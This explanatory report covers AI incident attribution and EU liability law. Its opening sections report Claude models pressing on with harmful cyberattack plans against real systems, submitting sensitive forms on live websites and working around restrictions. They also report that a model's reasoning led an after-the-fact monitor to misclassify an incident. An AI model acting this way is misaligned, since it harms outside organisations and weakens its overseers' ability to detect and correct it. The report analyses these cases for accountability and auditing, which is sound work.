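In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

The change rested partly on a form of replay. Researchers restored the most serious run, by Claude Mythos 5, to just before the model committed to a harmful plan, edited the evidence it saw, and let it continue. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. The share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. If the model had been going ahead because it falsely believed the systems were not real,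 weakening that belief should have made it do so less often.

The belief did matter in one condition. When a message said outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the July explanation was partly right, but the model abandoned the original route only when the message was unmistakable.

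In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal one, had stopped when it realised that its target was real. But when researchers replayed that part of the transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time. The original result was therefore partly luck, which is common when an agent produces a good outcome in a single run.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies, and language models graded many of the results. The restored transcripts also contained earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic searched its training for a root cause of the misbehaviour but found no single one.

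The open connection was still a cause. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first good evidence would have prevented most of the harm. Slow detection was a separate failure. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but the company found them only on 24 July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted a review. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August.

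### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and their real-world impact minimal.

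The form reached a real organisation because the model submitted it and the test ran on the live website. Leaving the form alone or running the test on a copy of the website would have prevented this. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic responded by removing live internet access from all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders straight away, but the model's tendency to submit the form remains. The change also doesn't cover employees' use of Claude for their work, during which some of the actions occurred.

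Late detection contributes to harm in a different way. Suppose an agent submits a form with false information to a public agency, and the agent's developer notices only weeks later. Faster detection would have let the agency discard the form sooner and might have prevented later cases, but it would have stopped that form only if a monitor had blocked it before submission.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it checks. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the earlier cybersecurity incidents, those that block actions as they happen worked reliably. But one kind that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A company that counts the model and the monitor as two independent safeguards would then overestimate its protection.

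### What a developer's own attribution is worth

In all four incidents that led to a post-mortem or an apology, the company first placed the main cause outside the model, in servers, a scaffold, instructions or a test environment. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer such explanations, since they can correct a prompt in a day, while a fault in the model may require more training and casts doubt on every product that uses it. But code changes are also easier to investigate, because they have dates and engineers can undo them to see what happens. Engineers can't do this with a disposition that developed during training, so even honest investigators in a hurry will tend to blame the code.

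The explanations also differ in how much evidence supports them. The Claude Code explanation has the strongest support of those that ruled out the model as the cause, because customers who used the same models directly did not have the problem and engineers tested the prompt line by line. xAI's explanation has the right dates and quotes the instructions, but it includes no comparison with another model. Anthropic's September reversal is more credible because it went against the company's interest and contradicted its own published conclusion.

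Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Anyone can compare a model inside a product with the same model called directly, but only while the fault is active. Kapoor and Stroebl released all their agents' logs, and Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check how Anthropic interpreted the evidence. They can't easily repeat the run, because the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in customers' versions. For the October cases, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request, so readers can't judge how clear the restrictions were.

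The obvious remedy is an independent investigator with access to the company's records. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the cybersecurity incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Such access helps the public less than it helps METR if the company can remove evidence before publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from an earlier report on a different subject, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

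## Outside auditors and European liability law

A company investigating its own failure has the logs, the old versions of its software and the engineers who wrote it. An outside auditor or a person injured by the system may have none of these. What they can prove depends on how much the companies involved let them see. In the European Union, it also depends on a new product liability law, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026.

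In an invented example, firm C sells a water heater with a built-in assistant. Firm A supplies the assistant's language model, and firm B supplies a search tool that finds passages in manuals. A customer asks for water at 50°C. The search tool ranks a passage from an older heater's manual first and one from the current manual second. On the older heater, level 7 meant 50°C. To save money, C's code passes only the first passage to the model. The passage's version number doesn't match the correct one in the model's instructions, but the model sets the heater to level 7 anyway. On the current heater, level 7 means 65°C, and the water scalds the customer.

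### What an auditor can establish

An auditor with access only to final outputs can buy the same heater, ask for 50°C twenty times and measure the water. If it comes out at 65°C every time, the heater is dangerous. Trying other temperatures would show that every setting follows the older heater's scale. This suggests that the assistant is using the old manual, but the water would be equally hot whether B's search returned that manual or A's model memorised it in training.

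A trace would show the old manual at the top of B's results, the single passage that C's code passed on, and the two version numbers in the model's input. With it, the auditor could tell where the first error occurred, but not which repair would have prevented the injury.

To find which component caused the failure, the auditor has to swap components or correct their outputs. Suppose any one of three changes is enough to get the right temperature: the current manual comes first, C's code passes on both passages, or another company's model replaces A's and responds with a question about the mismatched version numbers. The Shapley value then assigns a third of the blame to each firm's part.

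These tests use a fresh account and today's software, while a replay restores the customer's session. Suppose the assistant had stored her request to stop asking her questions. In ten continuations of her session, the other company's model sets level 7 nine times, about as often as A's model does when nothing changes. Correcting the search or C's code still works every time. Switching to the other model would therefore not have protected her, though it might protect other customers. The blame now divides equally between B's search and C's code.

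| Access | What the auditor can establish | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Whether the heater sets wrong temperatures, and how often | Nobody |
| Traces | What each component received and produced | C |
| Swapping components | Which repairs prevent this kind of failure | C, if its contracts with A and B allow it |
| Replay | Which repairs would have prevented this injury | A, B and C, which must all have kept their old versions |

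### The dispute over access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs miss too much. Nobody can try every input, so these auditors mostly find the problems they thought to look for. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain itself is little help, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the answer. These auditors also can't test components separately, such as a filter apart from the model behind it.

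Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access gives them code, documentation, training data, details of how the system is used, and the developer's test results. For the heater, the second kind is more useful. An auditor might discover within an hour of reading C's code that it drops the second passage, but could study A's weights for a year without learning this. Casper and colleagues focus mainly on single models, and their table of auditing techniques doesn't include swapping components or replaying a run.

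*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any type of model, lets auditors easily repeat their queries, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper is compatible with the previous one because it also discusses when auditors need more. An auditor who sees only outputs can show that the heater is dangerous, but not which firm's part made it so.

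Developers worry that audits could leak trade secrets or a model that criminals could misuse. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and suggest that developers may also fear what an audit would reveal about their products, including grounds for legal claims.

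They would address the security problem by letting auditors run analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules could come from financial auditing. They also argue that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. Their proposals are reasonable, though they concede that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

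The security objection is strongest against handing over weights, which a replacement test doesn't require. To test A's model separately, an auditor only has to send it passages and read its replies, as C does every day. Google's preferred method would therefore help considerably in finding the faulty part, if auditors could use it on each component and not just the finished product.

### Following the cascade from firm to firm

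In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), Neumann and Singh proposed that audits instead examine the "cascade", their term for the process in which components affect one another through a series of inputs and outputs. They say auditors should trace it from component to component, to find out how effects build up, and from organisation to organisation, to find out who controls each part.

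One invented example is a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. Her passing complaint about stress leads to a formal report, even though each component may have done what its maker intended.

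Neumann and Singh argue that auditors would struggle to find the cause in such a case, because current audits mostly test either the model alone or the whole finished product. Publishing the model's weights doesn't solve this, because the code around the model can remain secret.

Each organisation usually sees only the parts it manages, and typically nobody sees them all. In the heater case, B has the query and its own ranking but doesn't see the temperature the assistant set. A has the passage that C sent but not the better one that C dropped. The customer knows only what she asked for and how hot the shower was.

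C is in a much better position because every message between the components passes through its code. It can't see inside the model or the search, but it could record nearly the whole cascade. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with the firm that joined the parts. This works less well when B buys its own components from a fourth firm, or when an agent chooses its tools while it runs, so the chain differs from one request to the next.

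Neumann and Singh, borrowing a comparison from earlier work, liken many AI supply chains to a soup rather than a salad, because nobody can take an ingredient back out. The comparison fits some systems better than others. In the captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, the gains from separate repairs added up almost exactly, so auditors should measure how much the parts interact before assuming they can't be separated.

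The proposal is a research agenda, not yet a method. It recommends tracking data across company boundaries but includes no test of how well this works and leaves open who would make the companies take part. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that transparency also has risks, since revealing safety instructions could help people write prompts that get around them, and suggest disclosing such material selectively.

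### Who can claim, and for what

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, without requiring the injured person to show that anyone was careless. It covers products first supplied or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026, the date given in a correction published that May. Earlier products remain under the 1985 law that the directive replaces. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. The customer would sue under her country's law, so her position could be uncertain at first if her country misses that deadline.

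Software counts as a product, unless it is free, open-source software from outside any commercial activity. The directive's preamble specifically treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). A component can be a physical part, software or a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions. A's model and B's search therefore qualify as components, even if they run on remote servers.

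C is the manufacturer of the heater, and would be even if it had only put its name on a heater somebody else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is likewise the agent's manufacturer, but adds that the company doesn't have to compensate customers for money they lose. It contrasts the directive with the practice of the bank JPMorgan, whose customers bear the losses its agent causes.

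The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. It doesn't cover most of the failures described in earlier sections. An employee who loses five days of leave because of a wrong answer has no claim under it, and neither does a traveller whom a gate fails to photograph. The organisations whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests have no claim either, because the directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation. All of them may still have claims under other laws, such as contract law.

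The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm, including harm during tests before a product's release. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and one of them wanted it to cover development and testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its general law on AI. But the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and the fines collected by the EU's own AI Office go into the EU budget, not to injured people.

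### What the customer has to prove

The customer has to prove that the heater was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. She doesn't have to identify the faulty component in a claim against C, because C is also liable for defective components that it built into the heater or allowed others to connect to it.

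Several rules in the European Union's directive make her task easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order C to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. C can't refuse merely because the evidence contains trade secrets, since the court can take steps to keep them confidential. The court can also require C to present technical material in an understandable form. She could get the trace this way, but probably not a replay, because the duty covers only evidence C already has and a replay would be a new experiment.

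The court must also presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if C fails to disclose the evidence, if the heater breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes that the defect caused the damage if the heater is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes the defect, the causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and she shows that what she can't fully prove is likely.

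A heater that produces water at 65°C when asked for 50°C has an obvious malfunction, and a scald is the typical result. The customer could therefore win with little more than the auditor's twenty measurements. The presumption for complex cases would matter more if the assistant made this mistake once in 10,000 requests and nobody could reproduce it. The customer would still have to show that a defect was likely. C can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

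C can't avoid liability by showing that B's search began to return the wrong manual only after the sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, but this defence doesn't cover defects in software, updates or connected services under their control. C also can't limit its liability to her in its terms of sale, or pay less because another firm contributed to the accident. It might argue that she was partly at fault for telling the assistant to stop asking questions, and the court may reduce her compensation if it agrees.

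She can also sue A or B, but then it matters which component was faulty. A is liable only if its model was defective and made the heater defective. If more than one firm is liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them. This protects her if C goes bankrupt, but she would then need evidence about the components, which she doesn't need in a claim against C.

She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the heater went on the market. Few of the replays described in earlier sections would still work after ten years.

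### What the firms must prove among themselves

Suppose C pays the customer €30,000. The directive allows C to seek contributions from any other firm liable for the same damage, but it leaves the details to national law and has no formula for dividing the sum. A court might consider the firms' contracts and any carelessness, as well as what caused the damage. If the court relied on test results alone, each firm's share would depend on which tests the firms had been able to run.

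| Basis for dividing the €30,000 | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping components | €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Replay | €0 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Replay, but C has waived its claim against B | €0 | €0 | €30,000 |

The last row reflects a special rule for small software suppliers. C can't recover anything from B if B was a small enterprise when it put its search on the market and C agreed in their contract not to seek recovery. The customer can still sue B directly.

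A component maker such as A isn't liable if it proves that the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions. A could argue that C should have passed on both passages or fitted a valve that limits the temperature. A would want a replacement test to support this, and C would want one showing that a better model would have noticed the wrong version number. The swaps suggest that a bad design and a bad component both contributed here, and the directive doesn't specify how to apply the defence in that case.

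If C keeps few records, the customer therefore has fewer traces to use against it, but C would also have trouble rebutting a presumption or proving that B's search went wrong.

### What suppliers must tell C, and when

The AI Act requires suppliers to help C, but its strictest rules cover only high-risk systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Under changes made by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a feature counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it serves only convenience. The heater's assistant would be high-risk if the heater also fell under one of the listed product laws and needed an outside safety assessment.

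In that case, C must have written agreements with A and B that specify the information, technical access and other help C needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 changes explicitly added AI models to this rule and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are not.

A more specific rule applies when one company turns another's AI system into its own high-risk system, for instance by substantially modifying it, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

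The rule on written agreements has no such list, so what C gets will depend partly on its bargaining power. The agreement has to help C comply with the Act, but it doesn't necessarily have to help C find out why a particular customer was hurt. A could therefore meet its duties without keeping the model version that C would need for a replay. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act.

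Oversight is divided too. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but it generally supervises a system built on one only if the same company or group made both. The AI Office would therefore supervise A's model, while a national authority would supervise C's heater.

Whatever the level of risk, providers of general-purpose models must already give up-to-date documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their systems, according to the text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the July changes postponed them to 2 December 2027. For regulated products such as the heater, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If C starts selling the heater in January 2027, it will be liable for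 injuries from the first day, but the Act won't require A and B to agree on technical access for at least another 19 months. Until then, C has to negotiate for logs, test access and old versions in its own contracts.
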